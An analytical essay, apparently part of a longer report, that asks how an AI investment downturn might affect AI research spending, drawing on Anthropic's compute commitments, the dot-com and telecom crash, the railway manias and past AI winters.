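If earnings disappoint, the ECB expects the hidden debt to move gradually onto the companies' balance sheets and weaken their credit ratings, making borrowing more expensive. Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, told members of the European Parliament in November that large bond issues had already raised hyperscalers' borrowing costs in both dollars and euros.

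Higher interest rates alone would have little effect on their research. An extra percentage point on $680 billion of debt costs $6.8 billion a year, less than 1% of TrendForce's forecast for the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. The danger would be much greater if lenders refused to lend. A hyperscaler with negative free cash flow would then have to cut spending, and although construction is the largest item, research is paid for from the same cash.

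Smaller companies are more likely to face such a refusal. Elon Musk claimed in October that debt markets had almost completely closed to companies without substantial revenue from sources other than AI data centres. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes his claim alongside a warning in Anthropic's amended prospectus that some of its suppliers need outside finance to buy chips and build capacity, and that without it the capacity may arrive late, cost more or never arrive. Musk's SpaceX competes with the companies he was describing, so his claim is weak evidence of how bad conditions were. But the prospectus describes a real weakness, because a developer with plenty of cash could still lose research compute if its supplier ran out of money.

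### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppose an AI developer takes in $10 billion a year from customers and another $10 billion from selling new shares to a cloud company. The developer spends the whole $20 billion on compute from the cloud company, $6 billion to serve customers and $14 billion for research. Then customers spend 20% less, and the cloud company stops buying shares because it no longer expects them to rise.

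| | Boom | Downturn | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' payments | $10 billion | $8 billion | −20% |
| Cloud company's investment | $10 billion | $0 | −100% |
| Cloud company's sales to the developer | $20 billion | $8 billion | −60% |
| Compute for serving customers | $6 billion | $4.8 billion | −20% |
| Compute for research | $14 billion | $3.2 billion | −77% |

A 20% fall in customers' spending has cut research by 77%. Without the cloud company's investment, research would have fallen by 20%, from $4 billion to $3.2 billion. Research ends at $3.2 billion in both cases. The investment made the fall larger only because it had paid for so much extra research during the boom.

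The cloud company may be in more trouble than the developer. Half of its $20 billion in sales came from its own money, which is why the ECB warns that these deals "inflate the expected revenues" of both sides. If it borrowed to build data centres for $20 billion of yearly demand, it must now repay the loans out of $8 billion in sales. It will also have less to invest in other developers.

Similar links exist between real companies. Amazon and Google both own shares in Anthropic and do a great deal of business with it. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, warns that if either reduced its commitment, Anthropic would suffer as both a business partner and an investment. Chip makers often guarantee the future value of chips that smaller companies use as collateral. If chip prices fell, the chip makers would owe money on those guarantees just as their own sales were falling.

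The risk to research depends on how much of a developer's budget comes from its suppliers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic could have lost new investment from Amazon and Google without immediately cutting research. OpenAI was more exposed in 2025, when revenue from customers covered less than half of its costs.

### Do purchase commitments protect research?

A purchase commitment is a contract to pay for computing capacity in future years, often whether or not the buyer uses it. Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion in commitments by Anthropic in October 2026. An amended prospectus of November 10 gives a total of $900.9 billion, which also includes leases. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year from October 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

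Anthropic can leave some of its largest contracts more easily than others. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) describes the terms for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) covers the SpaceX agreements.

| Supplier | Amount | Contract period | If Anthropic wants less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | It pays the difference if it spends less than the minimum |
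| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | It pays the difference, and can cancel only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To June 2033 | It can cancel after a breach by Microsoft, or cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | It can cancel on 90 days' notice, after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027 |

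The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft would protect research compute at first, because Anthropic would save almost nothing by idling chips it had to pay for anyway. Researchers already use most of its compute. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. That leaves about $6.5 billion of its compute bill for research and other internal work.

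In the French study, companies short of credit found it easier to cut research than to restore it. Long compute contracts make research harder to cut, as does the prospect of losing trained staff. For a frontier developer, these contracts may matter more than staff, since Anthropic spends nearly three times as much on compute as on people.

But as of June 2026, customers' contracts guaranteed Anthropic about $10.8 billion of future revenue, less than a sixth of what it owes its suppliers in the year from October.

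By a rough calculation, Anthropic would run out of money around the middle of 2029 if its revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year, its costs other than compute stayed at the first-half rate of $16 billion a year, and it bought no compute beyond its commitments. In the year from October 2026, it would spend about $19 billion more than it earned, which its $132 billion of cash and short-term investments could easily cover. After that year, the commitments average $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, so the shortfall would grow to about $65 billion a year. If revenue fell by a third instead, the money would run out in the autumn of 2028. The share sale planned for November 2026 could postpone either date by up to a year.

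Cutting staff would do little to close the $65 billion shortfall, because Anthropic's whole payroll, at its first-half rate, costs about $6.3 billion a year. The company might still dismiss researchers, because payroll is one of the few large costs it can reduce without a supplier's agreement. It would then have too few people to design experiments for all its chips.

Anthropic would need revenue of about $133 billion a year, roughly twice its third-quarter rate, to cover its commitments after 2027 from its own sales. It would reach that level in about six months if it kept growing as fast as it did that quarter. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans its compute around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile, meaning it expects to do better nine times out of ten. Its commitments have grown since then, and a capability plateau could push its growth below that case.

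Anthropic's easiest way to save money is to end its two agreements with SpaceX. It could exit the first by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May. At full delivery, the two cost about $3.1 billion a month, almost as much as Anthropic's monthly compute bill in the third quarter. The calculation above probably includes this saving already, because the $70.7 billion seems to count SpaceX payments only until the earliest exit dates. About $50 billion of that total is payments to other suppliers.

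Leaving SpaceX would therefore take away a large amount of compute, which researchers could not keep using for free as they could the chips under the longer contracts. SpaceX can also give notice, but it has little reason to in a slump, when other customers would be hard to find. In a boom, it might want the chips for its own models or for a customer who would pay more.

Another $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments, according to Cape Fear Advisors, is in contracts that one side can end or that depend on conditions such as the supplier raising finance. For example, $34.9 billion of its commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its data centre. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion before October 2027. If these suppliers could not borrow enough to build, Anthropic would no longer owe some of its largest future payments,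 but its researchers would lose the compute those payments were meant to buy.

Amazon and Google, as suppliers, might also agree to easier terms, because they own shares in Anthropic and would lose money on both the shares and the contracts if those contracts pushed it into bankruptcy. They could let Anthropic pay later, take more shares instead of cash, or cancel capacity they had not yet built. The first two options could leave the research chips in place, but cancelling capacity would save money by reducing future research.

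## What happened to research after the dot-com, telecom and railway booms?

The best evidence on what happens to research after a technology boom comes from the crash of 2000 to 2002. In the late 1990s, investors paid very high prices for shares in internet start-ups ("dot-coms") and in the telecom companies building networks to connect them. The Nasdaq composite, an index dominated by technology shares, then fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. The National Science Foundation, a US government agency, had surveyed companies' research since 1953, so there is a good record of what happened to their research budgets.

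### A small fall in research

The table compares four measures of the boom and crash. The research figures cover R&D in the United States that companies paid for themselves, and come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. R&D expenditures, by performing sector and source of funds*. The venture capital figures come from Science and Engineering Indicators' *U.S. venture capital investment, by industry and Internet-related* (2008), and the telecom capital spending figures from USTelecom's *2023 Broadband Capex Report* (2024). The Nasdaq column gives the index's average for each year. Dollar amounts are in billions.

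| Year | Research | Research in 2017 dollars | Nasdaq | Venture capital | Telecom capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 145.0 | 206.8 | 1,795 | 21.1 | 71.8 |
| 1999 | 161.6 | 227.2 | 2,728 | 54.2 | 91.8 |
| 2000 | 182.8 | 251.4 | 3,784 | 105.0 | 118.1 |
| 2001 | 185.1 | 249.0 | 2,035 | 40.7 | 111.5 |
| 2002 | 177.5 | 235.0 | 1,540 | 21.8 | 72.0 |
| 2003 | 182.9 | 237.5 | 1,647 | 19.7 | 57.0 |
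| 2004 | 188.0 | 237.8 | 1,987 | 22.1 | 57.5 |
| 2005 | 204.3 | 250.4 | 2,099 | 22.8 | 62.1 |

Inflation-adjusted research spending fell by 6.5% between 2000 and 2002, but even at its lowest it was higher than in 1999. The Nasdaq's yearly average fell by 59% over the same two years. By 2003, telecom capital spending was down 52% from its peak and venture capital was down 81%.

Research spending also recovered first. Adjusted for inflation, it passed its 2000 level in 2006, when venture capital was still 75% below its peak. The Nasdaq did not regain its March 2000 high until 2015. Telecom capital spending was $89.6 billion in 2024 (USTelecom, *2024 Broadband Capex Report*, 2025), below its 2000 level even before adjusting for inflation.

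The fall was still unusual for research spending, which had grown in almost every year since the survey began. Wolfe (2004), in *Largest Single-Year Decline in U.S. Industrial R&D Expenditures Reported for 2002*, used preliminary figures to report that all industrial research spending, including government-funded work, fell 3.9% in 2002. That was the largest one-year drop in the survey's history, although spending fell more in 1970 when adjusted for inflation.

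Research spending also fell late. In 2001, the Nasdaq's average level fell by almost half, but companies spent slightly more on research than the year before. They cut research spending in 2002, about two years after share prices peaked. If AI companies reacted as slowly, a fall in their shares in late 2026 might not reduce their research spending until 2028.

Comparing 2002 with 2000 makes the damage look smaller than it was, because research spending had grown by about 6% a year after inflation during the 1990s. At that rate it would have reached about $340 billion by 2005, in 2017 dollars, but the actual figure was 26% lower. Some of that gap was probably unavoidable. Brown, Fazzari and Petersen attributed most of the 1990s research boom to plentiful finance, and research could not have kept growing at the same rate without it. But five years without growth would be serious for AI if,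 as with computer chips, each improvement takes more research than the last.

Start-ups do only a small part of American research, so changes in their research are hard to see in the national total. Science and Engineering Indicators' *U.S. venture capital total disbursements, by industry category* (2006) shows that venture capital for communications companies fell from $16.4 billion in 2000 to $2.6 billion in 2003. Across all industries, the number of companies that received venture capital fell from 6,429 to 2,355. Much of this money had paid for advertising and staff, so research at start-ups may have fallen less than their funding, but thousands of companies that might have tried something new had no money to do it.

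### The companies that cut

In 2002, makers of communications equipment, such as telephone network switches and optical gear, cut their R&D spending by more than American industry as a whole. Their spending fell by $9.2 billion, from $18.7 billion in 2001 to $9.5 billion in 2002, according to Science and Engineering Indicators' *Company and other nonfederal funds for industrial R&D performance in United States* (2008). The total for all industries fell by only $7.7 billion, so spending in the rest of industry rose by about $1.5 billion. Software companies cut their R&D spending by less than 2% in 2002 and raised it by 17% in 2003.

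Part of the drop in communications equipment research may reflect how the survey classified companies. It assigned each company to a single industry, based on where most of its payroll went. The National Science Foundation's *Research and Development in Industry* (2008) warns that if a company's payroll shifted from factories to sales, all of its research could be counted in a different industry. Lucent, Nortel and Cisco, three of the largest equipment makers, together cut about $2.7 billion between their 2001 and 2002 financial years, some of it outside the United States, so their cuts explain less than a third of the $9.2 billion drop.

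The companies' annual reports don't have this problem. The table shows approximate research spending near the peak of the boom and in 2003, along with the change in sales over the same period.

| Company | Main business | Research at peak | Research in 2003 | Change in research | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucent | Telecom equipment | $3.5 billion (2001) | $1.5 billion | −57% | −60% |
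| Nortel | Telecom equipment | $3.8 billion (2000) | $2.0 billion | −47% | −68% |
| Cisco | Internet equipment | $3.9 billion (2001) | $3.1 billion | −20% | −15% |
| Intel | Computer chips | $3.9 billion (2000) | $4.4 billion | +12% | −11% |
| Microsoft | Software | $3.8 billion (2000) | $4.7 billion | +23% | +40% |

Intel is the best evidence that a company can keep its research going through a crash. Its shares lost more than 80% of their value between 2000 and 2002. Its sales fell by 21% in 2001, but it cut research spending by less than 3% that year and was spending more than ever by 2002. Intel was still profitable and had little debt, so it did not depend on investors to fund its research.

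Lucent lost about $16 billion in the year to September 2001 and about $12 billion the year after. It cut research spending by more than half because its sales had fallen so far. Research still fell by a smaller proportion than sales, so its share of sales rose from roughly 11–12% before the crash to about 16% in 2001 and nearly 18% in 2003.

Many of those sales depended on Lucent's own money. At the height of the boom, it had promised about $8 billion in loans and guarantees to customers, many of them young telecom companies that used the credit to buy Lucent equipment. When those customers failed, Lucent lost both the loans and the orders. This was the circular financing described in the previous section, and in this case the losses did affect the research budget.

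Lucent owned Bell Labs, where researchers had invented the transistor in 1947. The laboratory survived, but Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and two years later the combined company ended its remaining basic research in physics. Nortel went bankrupt in 2009. Ericsson, Ciena and others bought its main businesses and took on many of its engineers, so some of its research continued under other owners. A group including Apple and Microsoft bought its patents for $4.5 billion in 2011.

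Small companies also cut research more than large ones. Those with fewer than 500 employees cut it by 8% in 2002 and had not begun to recover in 2003. Larger companies cut it by 3% in 2002 and were back above their 2001 level in 2003. The survey is less reliable for small groups of companies than for the national total, but the difference is consistent with the evidence that young companies depend more on outside money.

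### Too much fibre

The telecom companies failed because they had built networks for traffic that did not arrive in time. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, traces the boom to rapid improvements in fibre-optic cable, mobile phones and the internet, and to the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which opened local telephone services to competition. Nobody had much experience on which to base forecasts of demand, and the forecasts were badly wrong.

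WorldCom, then one of the largest carriers of internet traffic, made the most famous forecast when it said that traffic was doubling every 100 days. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's laboratories, and his colleague Kerry Coffman estimated in 1998 that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at WorldCom's rate but only eightfold at the slower one. A company that built for the faster rate would end up with roughly 250 times the capacity it needed.

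In June 2001, Deseret News reported that only 5% of the fibre in the ground was in use. That figure exaggerates the waste. Most of the cost of a new line comes from digging the trench and getting permission to dig, so it makes sense to lay many spare strands at once. New equipment had also multiplied the data each strand could carry. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* finds less overbuilding than the number of competing networks suggests, because companies often swapped or leased routes on each other's cables. Counting only the cables each company owned, it finds no evidence that too many companies had built long-distance networks.

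The financial losses were still real. Telecom companies accounted for about a quarter of the value of American corporate bond defaults in 2001, more than any other industry. Global Crossing, which had laid cables around the world, went bankrupt in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July after admitting to accounting fraud. Noam (2006) puts the industry's worldwide debt at more than $1 trillion and says telecom research "withered".

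The cables stayed in the ground, and bankruptcy made them cheaper to use. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion at 8% to build a network. It must earn $80 million a year just to pay interest. If it fails and a new owner buys the network for $100 million, that owner can charge far less and still make a profit. O'Trakoun (2025) concludes in *Seeing Double*, also for the Richmond Fed, that demand eventually caught up and the investment was not wasted.

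Companies that used the networks could then afford research that the networks' builders could not. Google's research spending rose from less than $50 million in 2002 to about $600 million in 2005. But the gains came several years later, went mostly to companies other than the builders, and did not help the researchers Lucent and Nortel had laid off. An AI downturn could similarly move research from companies that own too many chips to others that rent them cheaply.

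### The railway mania

In *Are bubbles good, actually?*, Harford (2025) reports that the historians he consulted, including Odlyzko, were less positive about the British railway mania of the 1840s than the usual account, in which some investors lost their money but Britain got its railways. People who defend technology bubbles often cite the mania.

Odlyzko estimates that total spending on the railway mania, as a share of the economy, was equivalent to $4 trillion to $5 trillion in the United States today, and nearly all of it came from individual investors. An index of railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Construction kept growing for two years after shares began to fall, and at its peak in 1847 it employed about twice as many men as the British Army.

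Railway construction continued because investors had already promised the money. Someone buying a £20 railway share might pay a deposit of £2, and the company could demand the other £18 in instalments as it built the line. The investor owed those instalments even if the share became almost worthless. Today's purchase commitments for AI computing have a similar effect, except that companies, not individuals, owe the money.

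In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, Odlyzko (2010) argues that investors ignored reliable evidence that there would be too little demand. A simple calculation should have worried them. In 1845, a mile of railway cost about £35,000 to build and brought in about £3,470 a year. If running the trains took 40% of that income, the remaining £2,080 was a return of about 6%. New lines could expect to earn less, because they would often serve smaller towns than the existing lines and would take passengers from each other.

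The railway crash doesn't show what would happen to AI research, because railway companies in the 1840s had no research departments. These became common in industry only decades later. Railway engineers did run experiments, such as Isambard Kingdom Brunel's trains in Devon, which were driven by air pressure instead of locomotives until he gave up the system in 1848. But the cost of such trials was part of the cost of building the line, so there is no separate research budget to track through the crash. Patent counts are a poor substitute, because Parliament made patents much cheaper in 1852 and the number jumped for that reason alone.

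The railway mania therefore shows that construction can continue long after share prices fall. It is also useful evidence about whether people eventually use what speculators build, but it provides no evidence that research survives a crash.

### Perez's theory of crash and deployment

The economist Carlota Perez has a theory of why technologies often spread after a crash. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she describes five technological revolutions since the 1770s, including one based on railways and one based on computers and telecommunications that began in 1971.

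Each technological revolution starts with an installation period. Investors looking for high returns pay for new infrastructure and many competing experiments, and share prices gradually rise beyond what profits justify. After a crash, governments may change the rules, and control passes from financiers to companies that make and sell things. A deployment period follows, in which the technology spreads through the rest of the economy.

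If Perez is right, a crash should change who pays for research more than it changes the amount. The years after 2000 fit this quite well. Venture capital collapsed, but Intel and Microsoft spent more on research, and total research spending fell only slightly. The new networks also came into general use.

The railways fit Perez's theory less well. She places their crash in the late 1840s and the deployment period after it. But Odlyzko (2022), in *The railway mania of the 1860s*, describes another huge mania in that later period, which added about as much track as the one in the 1840s and also relied on risky financial inventions and opaque accounts. The theory is compatible with such cases because it sets no fixed length for each period and allows more than one crash. Perez later treated the dot-com crash and the financial crisis of 2008 as two parts of the same turning point. This flexibility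 makes the theory hard to refute or use for prediction.

It is also unclear where AI fits in Perez's theory. She argued in 2024 that AI is part of the computer revolution, not the start of a new one. If so, that revolution's installation period ended years ago, and the theory gives no particular reason to expect a crash or a burst of deployment afterwards. Treating AI as a sixth revolution would give a reason to expect both, but it would contradict Perez's own classification.

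### A crash without foolish investors

The finance economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi showed in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) that share prices can rise and fall like a bubble even if investors make no mistakes. Their model begins with a new technology that only a few companies use. Nobody yet knows how productive it is, and people learn by watching the results.

Suppose investors expect a share in one of these companies to pay $5 a year forever. The technology is still a small part of the economy, so its failure would do little harm to anyone who owns a variety of shares. Investors therefore accept a 5% return and will pay $100 for the share. Then good results raise the expected payment to $8 a year, and the price rises to $160.

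The same good results make it likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. If it then disappoints, people could lose money on all their shares at once, and perhaps their jobs too. Investors can no longer avoid this risk, so they want a higher return for taking it. If they demand 8%, the price falls back to $100, even though the technology is doing well and they still expect $8 a year.

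Pástor and Veronesi tested their model on American railroads between 1830 and 1861 and on internet companies between 1992 and 2005. As each technology spread, its shares moved more closely with the rest of the market, which the model predicts. An ordinary bubble could produce the same pattern, though, because overpriced shares make up a growing part of the market as their prices rise.

The model doesn't explain everything about these booms. A higher required return would lower telecom share prices, but it would not leave 95% of the fibre unused. The model also doesn't explain why investors believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days when a better estimate was available, or why they overlooked the likely returns on a mile of railway. A crash can involve both foolish optimism and rational repricing, and share prices alone are not enough to distinguish between them.

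A fall in AI share prices is therefore weak evidence of a capability plateau. Prices might fall because AI has become important enough to threaten everyone's savings. Developers would then still have good reasons to train new models, though raising the money would cost them more. After a plateau, investors would also expect smaller payments. If the $8 in the example fell back to $5 and investors still wanted 8%, the share would be worth only $62.50, and the company would have less money for research and less reason to do it.

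### The booms that people forget

Railways and the internet are popular comparisons partly because we already know they succeeded. Suppose 20 technologies attract heavy investment and eight of them change the economy. Writers who choose their examples from those eight will find that the technology recovered from its crash every time, when the true rate is eight in 20.

Clean energy is a less encouraging comparison. Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan found in 2016 that venture capitalists had put more than $25 billion into American clean-technology companies between 2006 and 2011 and lost over half of it. Much of the money went to companies developing new materials and new kinds of solar cell, which investors then largely abandoned. Solar power did succeed, but mainly through a much older type of cell that Chinese manufacturers learned to make very cheaply, rather than through the research these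 investors had funded.

A plateau in AI might also resemble the one in passenger aircraft speed. Airliners today fly about as fast as those of the early 1960s, and the supersonic Concorde never made economic sense for most routes. Manufacturers kept doing research, but shifted it to fuel consumption, safety and noise because airlines would pay for improvements in those areas. AI developers could similarly shift from making models more capable to making them cheaper and more reliable, which would keep researchers employed without restoring the earlier pace of progress.

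People also tend to remember the booms in which investors lost money. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes the British railway mania of the 1830s, which was wildly speculative but ended up profitable for investors. It is much less famous than the mania that ruined people a decade later. The standard examples are therefore mostly booms in which the technology succeeded even though investors lost money, and we can't use them to estimate how likely that combination is. The earlier disappointments in AI, which the next section covers, are a better test of what happens when the technology falls short.

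### How AI differs

Unused chips lose their value much faster than unused fibre or railway track. Cloud companies usually spread the cost of AI servers over five or six years, while fibre can last for 25 and a railway embankment for more than a century. If demand arrived five years late, a $100 million fibre network would still have 20 of its 25 years left and be worth $80 million on a simple accounting basis. In a data centre that cost the same, about $80 million would have gone on chips and other equipment, most of it worn out or obsolete by then. The building might still be worth $16 million.

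An AI glut would therefore leave much less for later companies to use. It could still help researchers for a few years, while the chips were cheap and reasonably modern. Chip purchases might also recover sooner than telecom spending did, because a company has to replace its chips every few years to keep the same capacity, while fibre owners could wait much longer.

Rich companies pay for much of the AI boom, which should make research safer. Google and Microsoft today look more like Intel in 2000 than like Lucent. But profits offer only limited protection, because the established telephone companies were also profitable in 2000 and still cut their capital spending sharply. The big cloud companies also rely increasingly on lenders, as the previous section showed. And the AI boom is larger than the dot-com boom was. Richmond Fed (2026) calculates that AI investment has added more to American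 economic growth, even as a share of the economy.

AI also already has customers. Telecom companies laid fibre for traffic they hoped would come, whereas Anthropic was so short of compute in the third quarter of 2026 that it paid $5 billion for extra capacity at short notice. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, puts Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue at $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier.

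Strong sales did not protect suppliers in 2000, however. In the autumn of that year, six months after technology shares had peaked, Cisco's quarterly sales were about two thirds higher than a year before. By the following spring they had fallen 30% in a single quarter, because many of its customers had been spending investors' money and could not raise any more. Nvidia's sales could fall as suddenly if AI developers and neoclouds lost their funding. Spending by businesses and individuals to use AI is a better guide to demand because, except at start-ups living on venture capital, that money doesn't come from investors in the boom.

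## What happened when earlier AI technologies fell short of their promise?

The internet kept improving after the dot-com crash, so research budgets from those years are weak evidence of what would happen if the technology itself stalled. AI has had setbacks of that kind. Governments cut funding for AI research in the 1960s and 1970s because it had produced little they could use. A commercial AI boom collapsed in the late 1980s, and between 2020 and 2024 several large companies gave up on driverless cars. Periods when AI funding and interest fell after disappointing results are known as AI winters.

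### Government cuts in the 1960s and 1970s

Machine translation was the first big disappointment. In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated several dozen Russian sentences into English, and one of the project's leaders predicted practical systems in three to five years. The US Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation then paid for a decade of research. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, puts US spending on translation research nearer $12 million to $13 million (around $140 million today) than the usual figure of $20 million, which includes computer equipment and unrelated work.

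In 1964, the three agencies set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to review the results. Its 1966 report found that raw machine translations were mostly decipherable but slow to read and sometimes wrong. The committee estimated that human translation was cheaper overall for documents with more than about 20 readers, because the working time those readers would waste on the machine's version was worth more than the savings on translation. Paying someone to correct the machine's output didn't help much. At one Air Force division, corrected machine translations took 109 days to arrive, while outside translators took at least 65.

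ALPAC also set a demanding test, deciding that translation research was worth paying for only if it might save money or meet a practical need soon. There was no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

American agencies largely stopped funding machine translation for about 20 years. The report was not the only cause, since Georgetown had received no money after 1963 and projects at three other universities had ended by 1964. Some work continued. The University of Texas kept its project going until 1975 and revived it in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens. Georgetown's system stayed in use at nuclear laboratories in Tennessee and Italy.

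Britain's Science Research Council, a government funding body, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI as a whole. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he approved of factory automation and of using computers to study the brain, but found that attempts to build generally intelligent robots had achieved little. In *Brain boxes*, Bushell (2025) writes that British money for basic AI research "dried up quickly", and the field took about ten years to recover.

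The council may have made up its mind before Lighthill wrote his report. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council steered him towards its preferred conclusions beforehand. Edinburgh University, home of Britain's largest AI group, wanted an expensive American computer, and its researchers were quarrelling among themselves. One of them, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, sided with Lighthill, moved to Sussex University in 1974 and later did important work on computer vision.

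In the United States, AI research depended on funding from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, mostly at two universities and with few conditions. In 1973, Congress barred it from funding research without a direct military use. This was mainly a reaction to the Vietnam War and the military's influence over universities, and had little to do with the quality of AI. ARPA also spent about $15 million on a speech recognition programme between 1971 and 1976, but did not fund a successor, even though a system from Carnegie Mellon University met the programme's main targets.

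AI research as a whole may not have shrunk in the 1970s. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* argues that the funding cuts mainly hurt a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote the histories. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in 1978. These figures are better evidence of interest than of funding, since joining a society costs far less than running a laboratory, but they suggest that people kept entering the field after its largest sponsors had lost patience.

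Almost all of this money came from governments. AI had few products to sell, so sales could not have replaced the grants.

### The expert systems boom

Customers first paid for AI in the 1980s, when they bought expert systems, programs that apply rules written by hand. A rule for configuring computers might be "if the order includes more than two disk drives, add a second cabinet". A knowledge engineer interviewed human experts, turned their answers into rules and tested the program on real cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer found the rule responsible and asked the expert how to correct it.

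Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who co-founded three companies in the field, claimed that a few hundred good rules could match a skilled professional. The most famous evidence was XCON, which checked customers' orders for the computer maker DEC. It started with 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved the company more than $40 million a year. Companies such as IBM, General Electric and General Motors built their own expert systems. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts investment in 1985 at around $1 billion.

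The rules were expensive to maintain. By 1987, XCON had about 6,200 of them, and about half changed every year as DEC's products changed. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* reports that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. If each cost $100,000 a year, DEC was paying $5.9 million to save $40 million. But the number of rules depends on how complicated the products are, and hardly at all on how many the company sells. A company a tenth of DEC's size with equally complicated products might have needed almost as many staff to save only $4 million.

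Expert systems also failed abruptly outside the subjects their rules covered. Doug Lenat, an AI researcher, often told a story about a skin-disease program that diagnosed his rusty car with measles. The program had no rule for recognising that a car was not a patient, and could not learn one from its mistake. Lenat tried to solve this problem with Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge by hand, which he expected to take about 2,000 person-years. The project continued after the boom ended but never produced the general common sense he had hoped for.

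Even a program that worked might not save much. Senator gives the example of medical diagnosis, which is only a small part of a doctor's job. Many companies also sold expert systems without rules and left customers to write them, which was the main expense.

At a 1984 conference, Drew McDermott of Yale University described a possible "AI Winter" in which government programmes failed, start-ups closed and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. He called it unlikely, but most of it had happened by the early 1990s.

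### How cheaper computers destroyed the Lisp machine market

Most AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on the ordinary computers of the 1970s. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed a computer for it, and in 1980 some of them founded two rival companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., to sell such computers. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, puts the 1986 market for these computers at $200 million.

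| Company | Market share in 1986 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolics | 58% | Bankrupt in January 1993 |
| Lisp Machines Inc. | 13% | Bankrupt in April 1987 |
| Texas Instruments | 12% | Ended its Lisp machine line in 1991 |
| Xerox | 9% | Moved the business to a new company in 1988, which closed in 1989 |

Symbolics' product sales fell from $101.6 million in its 1986 financial year to $82.1 million in 1987 and $55.6 million in 1988, according to *Symbolics, Inc*, by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues. Revenue from training and other services doubled to $25.5 million over those years, but total revenue still fell by 29%. Early in 1987 the company dismissed 160 people, or 17% of its staff. A year later it had 730 employees and was about to cut another 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Symbolics to Lay Off About 30 Workers in Chatsworth* (1988).

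The main cause was competition from general-purpose workstations, made by companies such as Sun Microsystems. In 1988, a Symbolics machine cost between $36,000 and $125,000. A Sun workstation that ran Lisp well enough started at $14,000 and could also do many other jobs. A former Symbolics employee admits in *Symbolics Lisp Machines* that Lisp on ordinary hardware was not quite as good as on Symbolics machines, but good enough for most purposes. Sun's sales in 1988 were about $1 billion, roughly 13 times those of Symbolics, so it could spend far more to improve its products.

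AI software companies further hurt Symbolics by rewriting their products in C, a language that ran on almost any computer. Tech Monitor called this a "body blow" to the makers of specialised AI machines. The switch to C did not save the software companies, because cheaper hardware did not reduce the cost of writing and maintaining rules.

Symbolics treated its research much as companies did after 2000. When money first ran short, it cut sales and marketing and protected its researchers. Later, to save money in the short run, its investors forced it to delay or cancel research projects, including the one most likely to lower its prices, a chip that might have let it compete with cheap workstations. Graylin and colleagues think these delays and cancellations may have contributed to its final collapse.

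### Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation

Some of the private boom depended on public money. Symbolics had private investors and commercial sales, but many of its customers were building expert systems for the US missile defence programme known as "Star Wars". When government spending on such work fell, demand for Lisp machines fell too.

Governments spent heavily because they feared falling behind. Japan began its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to develop computers that could reason and hold conversations by the early 1990s. Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan might overtake them in computing as it had in television manufacturing. In 1983, DARPA started Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme costing about $1 billion. DARPA promised the Army robotic vehicles, the Air Force an assistant for pilots and the Navy battle-management software, as Issues in Science and Technology's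 *Computer technology* describes.

Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician sceptical of AI, took over DARPA's computing office in 1987. DARPA abandoned its driverless vehicle at the end of that year, although work on speech recognition went well. It later moved money from AI to supercomputers for scientific calculation. Computer research still received public money, but less of it went to AI.

Japan kept funding the Fifth Generation until its planned end in 1992 and then paid for a short follow-up. The whole effort cost a little under ¥57 billion, very roughly $300 million to $400 million at the exchange rates of the time. Its researchers built working parallel computers, which split a problem among many processors, but found few buyers for them. Like Lisp machines, these computers lost out to ordinary ones.

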